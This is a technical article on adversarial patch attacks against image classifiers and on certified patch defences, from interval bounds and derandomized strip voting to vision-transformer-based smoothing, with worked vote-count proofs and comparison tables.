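# Deformable adversarial patches and certified patch defences built on vision transformers

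## Adversarial patches, vision transformers and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with chosen pixels to make an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) give a wrong answer. A physical patch can be a printed sticker on a road sign or a table. Since research under that name began in 2017, some researchers have built stronger patches and others have built classifiers that withstand them.

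In 2022, one group from Fudan University and Tencent's Youtu Lab published both a certified patch defence and a deformable patch attack. In March, *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) described ECViT, a classifier whose answers, for many images, come with a proof that no patch of a given size could have changed them. Later that year, *Shape Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented DAPatch, an attack that optimises the patch's outline together with its texture. ECViT came first and assumes a square patch, so it is not a reply to DAPatch. Whether its proof also covers a deformed patch depends mostly on geometry.

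### How a patch attack works

Most earlier work on fooling classifiers changed every pixel of a picture, each by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch attacker leaves most of the picture alone and in exchange may do anything at all to one small part of it. In symbols:

x_adv = δ ⊙ M + x ⊙ (1 − M)

Here x is the original image, and δ is an array of the same size that holds the attacker's pixels. The mask M is an array with ones where the patch lies and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The resulting image takes the attacker's value where M is 1 and keeps the original pixel where M is 0. δ therefore determines the patch's texture, while M determines its outline, size and position. For years attackers put nearly all their effort into δ.

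To find a good δ, attackers usually assume white-box access, meaning they know the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The attacker starts with some pixel values under the mask, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's output, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. In their DAPatch tests, Chen and colleagues made this as hard as they could by choosing the class with the lowest score on the clean image.

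The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. In the untargeted case, this is the classifier's error rate on attacked images, so images it already got wrong inflate the figure unless the experimenters remove them first. The ASR also depends heavily on patch size. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) ran a targeted attack on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each 28×28 pixels, and tried every position for the patch. A 4×4 square succeeded on 19% of the digits, a 6×6 square on 45% and an 8×8 square on 80%. An ASR therefore means little without the threat model, which is the stated set of changes the attacker may make. McCoyd and colleagues allowed any pixel values inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the image.

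### GAP, LaVAN and PS-GAN

Later papers measure themselves against a handful of early attacks. The oldest, which the DAPatch paper lists as GAP, comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They wanted a sticker that an attacker could print without knowing the scene it would end up in, so they optimised one patch p over many images at once:

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

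The operator A pastes the patch onto image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. ŷ is the target class, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. In the best-known demonstration, VGG16, a standard image network, classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A patch trained on four networks also worked on a fifth that was not used in training, though such black-box patches have to be fairly large.

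Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, studied how small a patch could be if it only had to work in digital images, not in print. Optimising their loss raises the target class's raw score (the number the network computes before turning scores into probabilities) and lowers the score of the class the network currently ranks highest. With a 42×42 square near the corner of a 299×299 image, about 2% of the pixels, and a separate δ for each picture, they made Inception V3 output the target class in 91% of cases and some wrong class in 98%. The noise in these tests could fall outside the range of real pixel values, and shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original answer. So they also optimised over random images and positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done. With pixel values kept within the valid range, these more robust patches made the network choose the target class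 in 74.1% of attempts on unseen images.

The two groups disagree about why adversarial patches work. Brown and colleagues think the patch is far more salient to the network than any real object and drowns out the rest of the scene. Karmon and colleagues computed which pixels would have to change to restore the right answer, and in some pictures those pixels lay almost entirely outside the patch. Salience alone does not explain these pictures well, though Karmon and colleagues show only a few of them.

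Neither attack produces a natural-looking patch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) aim to fix this with PS-GAN, described in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*. They train a generator network to turn a seed picture, such as a child's scrawl, into an adversarial patch by minimising the sum of three losses. The first rewards patched images that a rival network cannot tell from clean ones, the second penalises distance from the seed picture, and the third lowers the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the true class. They place the patch using a map of the regions that most influence the classifier's decision. Once trained, the generator makes a 16×16 patch for a 128×128 image in about a tenth of a second without further access to the classifier, while the two older methods took over a minute.

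Making a patch look natural weakens the attack somewhat. On German traffic signs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 12.5% under the natural-looking patches, compared with 4.7% under GAP and 3.1% under LaVAN. When Liu and colleagues loosened the constraint on appearance, accuracy fell to 1.5%.

These methods all optimise the patch's contents, and PS-GAN also optimises its location, but none optimises its outline. Brown and colleagues allowed a mask of any shape and used a peace sign for one disguised patch, but they chose that shape by hand and did not adjust it by gradient descent. Circles and squares were the default, and Chen and colleagues tested GAP and LaVAN with both shapes when comparing them with their own deformable outlines.

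### Two defences that did not hold

The obvious defence is to clean the image before classifying it. *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) does this using the gradient of the classifier's loss, which tends to be large around a patch, so the method looks for dense clusters of large gradients and masks them out. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) uses the image's pixel values instead. Neighbouring pixels inside a patch tend to differ sharply, so the method scales each pixel down according to how abruptly the image changes there. Both methods looked effective in their inventors' tests.

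Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, repeated those tests on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and largely reproduced the good results. Then they changed one thing. They let the attacker optimise against the whole pipeline, cleaning step included. For gradient smoothing they computed gradients straight through the smoothing operation. Watermarking was more awkward, because its masking step has no usable gradient, so they ran that step normally in the forward direction and pretended on the way back that it had done nothing. Accuracy under attack collapsed, even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image:

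| Patch size | Smoothing, attack ignores defence | Smoothing, attack includes defence | Watermarking, attack ignores defence | Watermarking, attack includes defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Hayes had himself discussed attacks that get around such defences, so the weakness was not a complete surprise, but the size of the drop is still striking. It comes from how people test empirical defences, which are supported only by trials against known attacks. A defence should be judged by its accuracy under the worst patch in the threat model. Nobody can search through all possible patches, so a tester runs one attack and counts the images that survive. A better attack may break some of those survivors, while any image already broken still counts as a failure. Accuracy under a tested attack is therefore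 an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and it can be a very loose one, as the 78% in the table shows.

### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the interval certificate

A certified defence bounds the same quantity from below. For a given image, it tries to prove that no attack in the threat model changes the prediction, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The defence's clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that it labels correctly, and its certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and proves safe.

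Suppose a defended classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and the robustness proof succeeds for 50 of those 80. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 50%. Wrongly labelled images do not count towards certified accuracy even if the proof succeeds for them, because it only guarantees that their labels will stay wrong. If an attack on all 100 images flips 12 of the correct answers, 68 remain correct, so worst-case accuracy is between 50% and 68%. The 18 images that account for this gap have neither a proof nor a known patch that works. A stronger attack could show that some of them are vulnerable, or a tighter proof could show that they are robust.

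Chiang and colleagues built what they describe as the first certificate of this kind for patches, using interval bound propagation, a technique from earlier robustness research. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside it has its known value. The method passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is a pixel under the patch and b is a clean pixel with value 0.5, its output must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. For a whole layer with weight matrix W, the method passes the midpoints of the ranges through the layer as ordinary inputs and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of W. If the lowest possible score of the true class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can change the prediction. The certificate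 holds if this is true at every position.

The ranges are wider than necessary because the arithmetic ignores that one pixel affects many units at once. An image may therefore fail the test even when no patch would fool the network. Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges tight, which lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, their best network reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch, using an architecture that can reach about 89% clean accuracy. On MNIST, certified accuracy was close to accuracy under a tested attack. Averaged over three networks, the figures for 5×5 patches were 62.0% certified and 66.1% under attack, the latter measured on 400 images.

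The computation required grows quickly with image size. An n×n patch fits into an m×m image in (m − n + 1)² positions, so a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 784 possible positions. A 32×32 patch in a 224×224 photograph has 37,249, and each needs its own pass through a much larger network. Training on only a few positions at a time made the method faster, but the authors still thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Later certified defences did scale to ImageNet, using other methods. Some use convolutional networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, and others take a vote over strips of the image. ECViT is a strip-voting method that uses a vision transformer to classify each strip.

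### How a vision transformer reads an image

Until 2020 nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and build up larger features layer by layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that the transformer, a design from language processing, can classify images without a convolutional network. After pre-training on large amounts of data, it did about as well as the best convolutional networks or better, with considerably less training computation.

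The network first cuts the image into tiles. A 224×224 image cut into tiles of 16×16 pixels gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 tiles. The original paper calls these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. Each tile has three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a vector called a token. The network adds one extra token, the class token, which doesn't represent any tile. The tokens don't yet record where their tiles came from, so the network adds a learned position code to each.

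The tokens then pass through a stack of self-attention layers. For every pair of tokens, each layer computes a weight for how relevant one is to the other. Each token becomes a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, which a small network then processes. After the last layer, a classifier computes a score for each class from the class token, which by then has drawn on the whole picture.

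A 32×32 adversarial patch overlaps four to nine of the 196 tiles, depending on how it lines up with the grid. Self-attention can spread the patch's effect to every other token in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network with small filters needs many layers to spread it that far. But self-attention also works with any number of tokens, so a defence can remove the patch's effect by leaving out every tile the patch touches, and the network can still classify the image from the remaining tokens.

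## 2020: certifying a classifier by votes over image strips

Convolutional networks, like vision transformers, can classify an image with most of it hidden. Levine and Feizi (2020) built a certificate on this ability in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, some months before vision transformers appeared. Their defence classifies many copies of an image, each with only one narrow strip visible, and takes a vote. A small patch misses most of the strips, so the attacker cannot influence most of the votes.

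### From scattered pixels to strips

Levine and Feizi had earlier built a defence against sparse attacks, in which the attacker may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. It classifies the image repeatedly, each time using only a few randomly chosen pixels with the rest blanked out, and returns the most frequent answer. An m×m patch amounts to m² changed pixels, so this defence also covers patches, but it doesn't make use of the pixels being next to each other. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, it certified 13.3% of images when 25 pixels were left visible, and none when 50 or more were.

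A patch is less likely to cover any of the visible pixels if they lie together. In an 8×8 image, a 3×3 patch covers at least one of four randomly scattered pixels 46% of the time, but it overlaps a randomly placed 2×2 block only 25% of the time.

Strips also remove the need for random sampling. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 pixels from a 28×28 digit, so the older defence had to sample, and its guarantee held only with high confidence. A strip of fixed width has only one possible position per column, so the classifier can evaluate them all and count the votes exactly, which is why the method is called derandomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10 it takes 32 passes through the network, while the older defence needed 10,000 to 100,000. Counting every strip certified 57.4% of images, compared with 50.4% when Levine and Feizi sampled strips at random.

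### What counts as a vote

The defence makes w copies of an image w columns wide, each showing only a band of b adjacent columns. The first copy keeps columns 1 to b, the second keeps columns 2 to b + 1, and so on, with bands that pass the right edge continuing from the left. Levine and Feizi gave hidden pixels a special value, encoded in extra colour channels, so that the network could distinguish them from black ones. An ordinary network, trained on images masked in the same way, scores each copy. The defended classifier returns the class with the largest n_c, where n_c is the number of bands that vote for class c.

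In the original rule, the classifier votes on each band for every class whose probability reaches a threshold θ. With θ = 0.3, a band can produce up to three votes, or none if no class reaches the threshold. Abstaining is useful on handwritten digits, where many bands are entirely black and a forced guess would add a meaningless vote. Voting for several classes was meant to help when there are many classes and the right one often ranks second or third. Compared with counting only each band's top class, the threshold raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, but by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10.

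*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler rule that counts one vote per band, for the class with the highest score. Chen and colleagues kept the threshold and set it to 0.2. The same proof works for both rules.

### Why a large lead is safe

Suppose the patch covers columns i to i + m − 1. A band that starts at column x covers columns x to x + b − 1. The two overlap exactly when x lies between i − b + 1 and i + m − 1, so the number of bands the patch touches is at most

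Δ = m + b − 1

All other bands contain only original pixels. The network receives the same input as before and casts the same votes. At worst, the attacker makes all Δ touched bands withdraw their votes from the winner c and give them to one rival c′. The winner then loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. The prediction is therefore safe if

n_c > n_c′ + 2Δ for every other class c′

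The argument applies to any network architecture. It depends on the patch's width but not its height, which matters when the patch is not square. Levine and Feizi's own condition is slightly looser because their classifier breaks ties in favour of the class listed first, so a lead of exactly 2Δ is enough if the winner is listed before the rival.

In an image 224 columns wide, a 32×32 patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands of width 19. With one vote per band and a single rival class, the winner's lead must exceed 100, because each changed vote can reduce the lead by two. If the vote is 163 to 61, the lead is 102, and the worst attack leaves the winner ahead by 113 to 111. If it is 162 to 62, the same attack produces a tie at 112, and the certificate fails.

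The winning class needs fewer votes if the remaining votes are scattered among the other classes. For example, 125 votes are enough if no other class has more than 24. Levine and Feizi point out that conventional randomized smoothing often can't exploit this, because it treats every vote the winner did not get as a vote for a single rival.

### How wide the band should be

A wider band shows the network more of the object, but the patch also touches more bands. At b = 37, the 32×32 patch can touch 68 bands, and the winner needs 181 of the 224 votes instead of 163. The extra width helps certification only if it makes the network accurate enough to gain those 18 votes. At b = 81, the patch can touch half of all the bands, and even a unanimous vote fails the condition. Bands one pixel wide lower the requirement to 145 votes, but the network then has to recognise the object from a single column.

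Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, with 5×5 patches and θ = 0.3:

| Band width (of 32 columns) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

As the band widens, clean accuracy keeps rising after certified accuracy has started to fall. Someone who cares mostly about unattacked images would choose a wider band than someone who wants to certify as many images as possible. The best width for certification did not seem to depend on the patch size, so one trained network can be used for several sizes by changing only m in the formula.

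The method certified 57.6% of separate CIFAR-10 test images, nearly twice the 30.3% that Chiang and colleagues had reached with interval bounds. Training took 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 15.4. Interval bounds remained better on MNIST, certifying 60.4% compared with 52.4%. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's method certified 13.9% of 1,000 test images against a 42×42 patch, and its clean accuracy was 44.6%. Gradient smoothing kept about the same accuracy under the adaptive attack by Chiang and colleagues, but without a guarantee.

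The reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, disagreed about whether it was more than a collection of tricks. The conclusion in the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) was "not technically deep, but the results are strong". That seems fair, since the proof is little more than a count of overlapping intervals.

### Blocks instead of bands

Levine and Feizi also tried keeping a square block of side b visible. A block can overlap an m×m patch from m + b − 1 starting positions in each direction, so the patch touches at most Δ = (m + b − 1)² of the h × w blocks. The condition on the lead is otherwise unchanged.

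A block can show more of the image than a band that is equally likely to touch the patch. In a 224×224 image, a 32×32 patch touches about 22% of all 75×75 blocks and about 22% of all bands of width 19, but the block contains 5,625 pixels and the band 4,256. Yet bands did better in the experiments, certifying 53.2% of images on MNIST, compared with 44.0% for blocks, and 58.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.1%. One likely reason is that a band runs the full height of the image and so crosses the object more often, while many blocks show only background.

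Block smoothing also takes far more computation, because a 224×224 photograph has 50,176 blocks but only 224 bands. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, block smoothing took 851 seconds and column smoothing took 31. Salman and colleagues later made block smoothing practical on ImageNet by skipping most positions, but on their largest network its certified accuracy was still up to five points lower than with bands.

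### Networks with a narrow view

Even bands are slow, because each needs its own pass through the network. A convolutional network gets all its local votes from a single pass if each feature's receptive field, the part of the image it depends on, is small. In a standard ResNet-50, the receptive field measures 483×483 pixels, larger than a whole 224×224 photograph, so a small patch lies within the receptive fields of most features.

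In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied what a patch does inside such a network. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 3% of the pixels and recorded the class that each local feature favoured. The share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, while the final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the images. The patches also produced some extremely large local scores, a few of which can decide the result because a normal network averages its features.

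A narrow receptive field limits how many local scores a patch can affect, but the defence also has to limit how much each score counts. Three defences built on BagNets, an existing family of networks with small receptive fields, but handled the scores differently.

Clipped BagNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, clips each local score to a fixed range before averaging. If the range has width r and a patch can affect k scores, the patch can change the difference between two classes' totals by at most 2kr. If the top class leads every other class by more than that, the patch cannot change the prediction, by the same reasoning as with bands. The method certifies only 7.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image.

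PatchGuard instead detects a cluster of unusually strong scores and masks it. The patch can reach only a few features, so the attacker must make them very large to change the prediction, and the defence then finds and removes them. Features small enough to avoid detection have little effect. Xiang and colleagues base a robustness proof on this constraint, and the method certifies 26.0% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image.

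The defender has to choose the size of PatchGuard's mask beforehand from an upper bound on the patch size. Salman and colleagues list the certified accuracy for three choices on ImageNet:

| Mask built for patches of | Patch of 1% | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| 3% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

A defender who slightly underestimates the patch size loses the whole guarantee. Derandomized smoothing degrades gradually, certifying 17.7%, 14.0% and 11.2% at the three patch sizes in the same comparison.

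Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, took voting furthest. Their network, BagCert, outputs a 0 or 1 for each class at each position and adds these up, so no single score can dominate. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth curve when computing gradients. This lets them train the network directly for a large certified lead, whereas Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard add clipping or masking after training.

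BagCert also uses a more exact count than the 2Δ rule, which assumes that every vote the patch touches belonged to the winner. Some of those votes may already have been the rival's, so the attacker gains nothing by changing them. For each patch position, BagCert ignores the votes that the patch can reach and checks whether the winner's lead among the rest is larger than the number of votes ignored.

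In the band example, suppose every third band from column 3 to column 222 votes for the rival, which gives it 74 votes to the winner's 150. The lead of 76 is below 100, so the simple rule does not certify the image. The finer check does, because any 50 neighbouring bands include at least 16 that already vote for the rival. The attacker can therefore turn at most 34 of the winner's votes, and the winner still leads by 116 to 108. Metzen and Yatsura report that the finer check usually certifies about three percentage points more images with the same network. The papers by Salman and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both state the simple rule, so their networks might certify somewhat more images than reported.

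BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 5×5 patches. For ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, Chen and colleagues list BagCert at 46.0% clean and 23.0% certified accuracy. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), BagCert certifies 50,000 ImageNet images in seven minutes. Column smoothing took Levine and Feizi about 2.5 GPU-seconds per image, or roughly 35 GPU-hours for 50,000 images.

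This speed depends on a special kind of network, and none of the three defences exceeds about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Derandomized smoothing works with any classifier that can take a band as input, so it can benefit from better networks, including the transformers that researchers tried from 2021. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) names it as one of the two main approaches at the time designed to work with any architecture, the other being to mask pixels in the image.

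### Why the baselines disagree

Papers that compare themselves with derandomized smoothing use surprisingly different figures for it. All of the following are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a patch covering 2% of the image:

| Source of the figure | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, as listed by Salman and colleagues | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Salman and colleagues, retrained, b = 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
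| Chen and colleagues, retrained, b = 25 | 64.7% | 24.7% |

The 14.0% fits Levine and Feizi's 13.9%, although they used a 42×42 patch rather than a 32×32 one. They probably worked with images 299 pixels wide, where a 42×42 patch covers 2% of the area. That would also explain why Salman and colleagues report Levine and Feizi's band width as 19 when the original paper gives 25, because 19 pixels is nearly the same share of a 224-pixel width as 25 is of a 299-pixel width.

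Salman and colleagues found that a ResNet trained on bands soon overfits, so they stopped training early. They also started from a network already trained on whole ImageNet pictures. They say an earlier checkpoint improved certified accuracy by "nearly 10%", but their table shows a rise of only about four points.

Chen and colleagues' baseline is another 6.4 points higher. The wider band explains little of this, since they still report 23.5% at b = 19. Most of the gap must come from other differences in the set-up. They trained for 120 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 30, used a different optimiser and let bands vote by threshold. No published comparison separates these effects. Chance is also a poor explanation for the full gap of more than ten points from the original figure, since sampling error with 1,000 test images is only about two points either way.

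The effect of band width on a ResNet-50 is unclear. Salman and colleagues got 19.0% when they trained with bands of width 19 and tested with bands of width 37, but about 27% when they used width 37 for both. Chen and colleagues report 21.9% at width 37, below their result for narrower bands. The choice of baseline therefore matters. A new method that certifies 30% of ImageNet images is 16 points better than derandomized smoothing by the oldest figure, but only about 5 points better by Chen and colleagues' figure for narrower bands.

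## 2021: vision transformers replace convolutional networks in the vote

In October 2021, five months before ECViT, Salman and colleagues at MIT replaced the ResNet in Levine and Feizi's defence with a vision transformer, leaving the proof unchanged. On ImageNet, against patches covering 2% of the image, a mid-sized transformer certified 31.6% of images, while a ResNet of about the same size certified 18.3%. The transformer was more than ten times faster.

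The robustness comes from the vote, and the transformer helps because it classifies narrow strips more accurately than a convolutional network does. Transformers are not robust to patches by themselves. Salman and colleagues broke undefended networks of both kinds with simple patch attacks, although some early work suggested that transformers withstand adversarial changes better than convolutional networks do.

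### Why a transformer suits a mostly hidden image

A strip 19 pixels wide contains about 8% of a 224×224 photograph, and the rest is blank. A convolutional network slides its filters over the whole picture, including the blank area. Near the strip's edges, the filters mix visible pixels with blank ones. The network also needs many layers to connect the top of the strip with the bottom.

Self-attention connects the whole band in the first layer, and the network can learn to give blank tiles little weight. Salman and colleagues offer this explanation as an untested intuition. They did measure accuracy on single bands, and on ImageNet their small transformer outperformed a ResNet-50 by up to 12 percentage points.

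### Dropping the hidden tokens

The defence also saves work by leaving out the blank tiles altogether. For each band, it

1. blanks every pixel outside the band, cuts the whole masked image into tiles and encodes each with its position;
2. drops every token whose tile is completely hidden;
3. passes the remaining tokens through the self-attention layers, which produce the band's vote.

Because the position codes refer to the full image, a token from the far right of the photograph still encodes its original position when most of its neighbours are gone. In tests by Salman and colleagues, dropping the hidden tokens barely changed accuracy.

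The number of tokens that remain depends on how the band lines up with the grid. If a 19-pixel band starts on one of the first 14 pixels of a 16-pixel tile, it touches two of the 14 tile columns. If it starts on either of the last two, it touches three. Each tile column holds 14 tokens, so 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens remain, with an average of just under 30. Bands that wrap around the image edge give the same counts because 224 is a multiple of 16.

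A transformer layer does two main kinds of work. Self-attention compares every token with every other token, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. The fully connected operations process each token separately, and their cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's vector, the cost of a layer grows roughly as

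n²d + nd²

Reducing the tokens from 196 to 28 makes the first term 49 times smaller and the second 7 times smaller. With 42 tokens, the factors are about 22 and 4.7. Since d is usually larger than 196, the second term dominates, and the overall reduction for a typical band is much closer to a factor of 7 than 49.

The defence still needs 224 passes per image, but each takes about a seventh of the normal computation, so together they equal roughly 32 full passes. The published timings agree well with this. ViT-B, the largest of the three transformers, takes 0.95 seconds to classify 1,024 images normally and 31.5 seconds with the vote, or 33 times as long. A ResNet-50 goes from 0.67 to 149.5 seconds, which is 223 times as long and almost exactly one full pass per band.

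### Tiles that are only partly visible

Two tile columns span 32 pixels, but the band spans only 19. The remaining tokens therefore represent tiles that include a total of 13 hidden pixel columns, where a patch could lie without touching the band.

This doesn't affect the certificate, because the defence blanks the hidden pixels before it encodes the tiles. A token at the edge of the band then depends only on its visible pixels, a fixed blank value and its position. A patch outside the band cannot change any of these, so the network's input and vote stay the same, and the limit of m + b − 1 affected bands still holds.

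If the defence encoded the original image first and dropped tokens afterwards, the tokens at the band's edges would also carry information from outside the band. A 32-pixel patch could then influence up to 66 bands instead of 50, and the winner's lead would have to exceed 132 votes instead of 100. A program that still used the threshold of 100 would issue invalid certificates.

Salman and colleagues set hidden pixels to zero, without Levine and Feizi's extra colour channels, and still replicated the earlier results. The proof holds either way, since it only requires that the blank value not depend on the original pixels.

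### ResNets and transformers compared

Salman and colleagues paired three transformers (Tiny, Small and Base) with three ResNets of similar or larger size. All six started from networks pre-trained on whole pictures and then trained on bands of width 19 with the same settings. The figures below are for a 32×32 patch, about 2% of the image:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
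|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 |
| ViT-T | 5 million | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

The transformer does better in every pair, and ViT-S even outperforms a Wide ResNet with nearly six times as many parameters. ViT-S and ViT-B also exceed PatchGuard's 26.0%, the best earlier result at this patch size.

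Part of the transformer's advantage was already present on whole pictures, where the original ViT-S was right 79.7% of the time and the original ResNet-50 76.1%. That gap of less than four points grows to twelve under the vote, so most of the advantage does seem to come from how the two networks handle bands. The evidence is weaker for the smallest pair, because moving from whole pictures to the vote lowered clean accuracy by about as much for ViT-T (19.8 points) as for ResNet-18 (19.1).

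The choice of band width also favours the transformers. Training at width 37 raised the ResNet-50's result to about 27%, while ViT-S at its best training width gained only 1.3 points over its result at width 19. With each network at its best width, ViT-S leads by about six points instead of thirteen, so more than half of the original gap comes from training the ResNet on bands that were too narrow for it.

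The transformers also outperformed ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but by smaller margins. With bands of width 4 and a 4×4 patch, ResNet-50 reached 86.4% clean and 59.0% certified accuracy, ViT-S reached 88.4% and 63.8%, and ViT-B reached 90.8% and 67.6%. Transformers are difficult to train from scratch on such a small dataset, so Salman and colleagues started from the ImageNet networks and enlarged each 32×32 picture to 224×224 inside the model. They still checked the guarantee on the original 32×32 pixels.

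### Wider bands at test time

A network trained on bands of one width can vote on bands of another. ViT-B, trained at width 19, gave these results on ImageNet against a 32×32 patch:

| Band width at test time | Most bands the patch can touch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 50 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| 25 | 56 | 71.1% | 38.8% |
| 37 | 68 | 73.2% | 38.2% |

Certified accuracy hardly changes, even though the required lead grows with the band width. The wider view evidently produces enough additional correct votes to offset this. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues confirmed the steep drop that Levine and Feizi had found with wider bands, but they saw no such drop on ImageNet for either kind of network.

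A model can therefore train on narrow bands, which need less compute because they leave fewer tokens to process, and use wider ones when deployed. The wider bands are slower at test time, with ViT-B taking 58.7 seconds per 1,024 images instead of 31.5.

The resulting clean accuracy of 73.2% is about three points below that of an undefended ResNet-50 (76.1%) and nearly nine below that of an undefended ViT-B (81.8%). Salman and colleagues call it comparable to a standard model's accuracy on the basis of the ResNet-50 figure, which is a generous comparison for anyone who already uses ViT-B. The loss may be worse for pictures in which the object fills only a small region because, as Salman and colleagues note, many bands then miss the part that identifies it.

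### Using every tenth band

Neighbouring bands show almost the same pixels, so the defence can skip most of them. With a stride of s, it uses only every s-th band. A stride of 10 leaves 23 of the 224 bands, starting at columns 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 221.

The m + b − 1 bands that a patch can touch start at consecutive columns, so the patch can now touch at most

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1) / s⌉

of the remaining bands, where the brackets mean rounding up. The appendix by Salman and colleagues prints this formula without b, but their results fit only the version that includes it.

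For ViT-B with bands of width 19, the figures are:

| Bands used | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| Every fifth | 69.0% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 6.3 |
| Every tenth | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

With every tenth band, exactly the same images are certified against 1% and 2% patches, so the certified accuracies are identical. Patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image are 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide and overlap bands at 41, 50 and 57 starting positions. Dividing these counts by ten and rounding up gives Δ = 5, 5 and 6, and the certificate depends on the patch only through Δ.

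The rounding also explains why the stride hurts certification most for the smaller patch. With all bands, certifying against a 1% patch requires a lead of at least 83 votes out of 224, or 37%. With 23 bands, it requires a lead of at least 11 votes, or 48%. For a 2% patch, the requirement rises only from 45% to 48%, because the patch overlaps 50 starting positions, which divide evenly by the stride of 10. Width 19 therefore happens to suit this stride. At width 25, the 2% patch overlaps 56 starting positions, which round up to six bands, and certified accuracy falls from 38.8% to 35.2%.

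The formula assumes evenly spaced bands, but the spacing is uneven at the image edge. Because 224 is not a multiple of 10, the band starting at column 221 is only four columns away from the one starting at column 1. If both are in use and bands wrap around the edge, a 32-pixel patch at the far left touches six bands. Leaving out the last band brings the maximum back to five. If the published test used all 23 bands, the figure the formula strictly supports at 2% is 31.4%, the result for Δ = 6.

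The gain in speed is large. At 3.2 seconds per 1,024 images, ViT-B with a stride of 10 is about as fast as PatchGuard and roughly five times slower than an undefended ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues probably calculated the strided times from the full times, because they equal the full times divided by the stride almost to the last digit.

### Images that may already contain a patch

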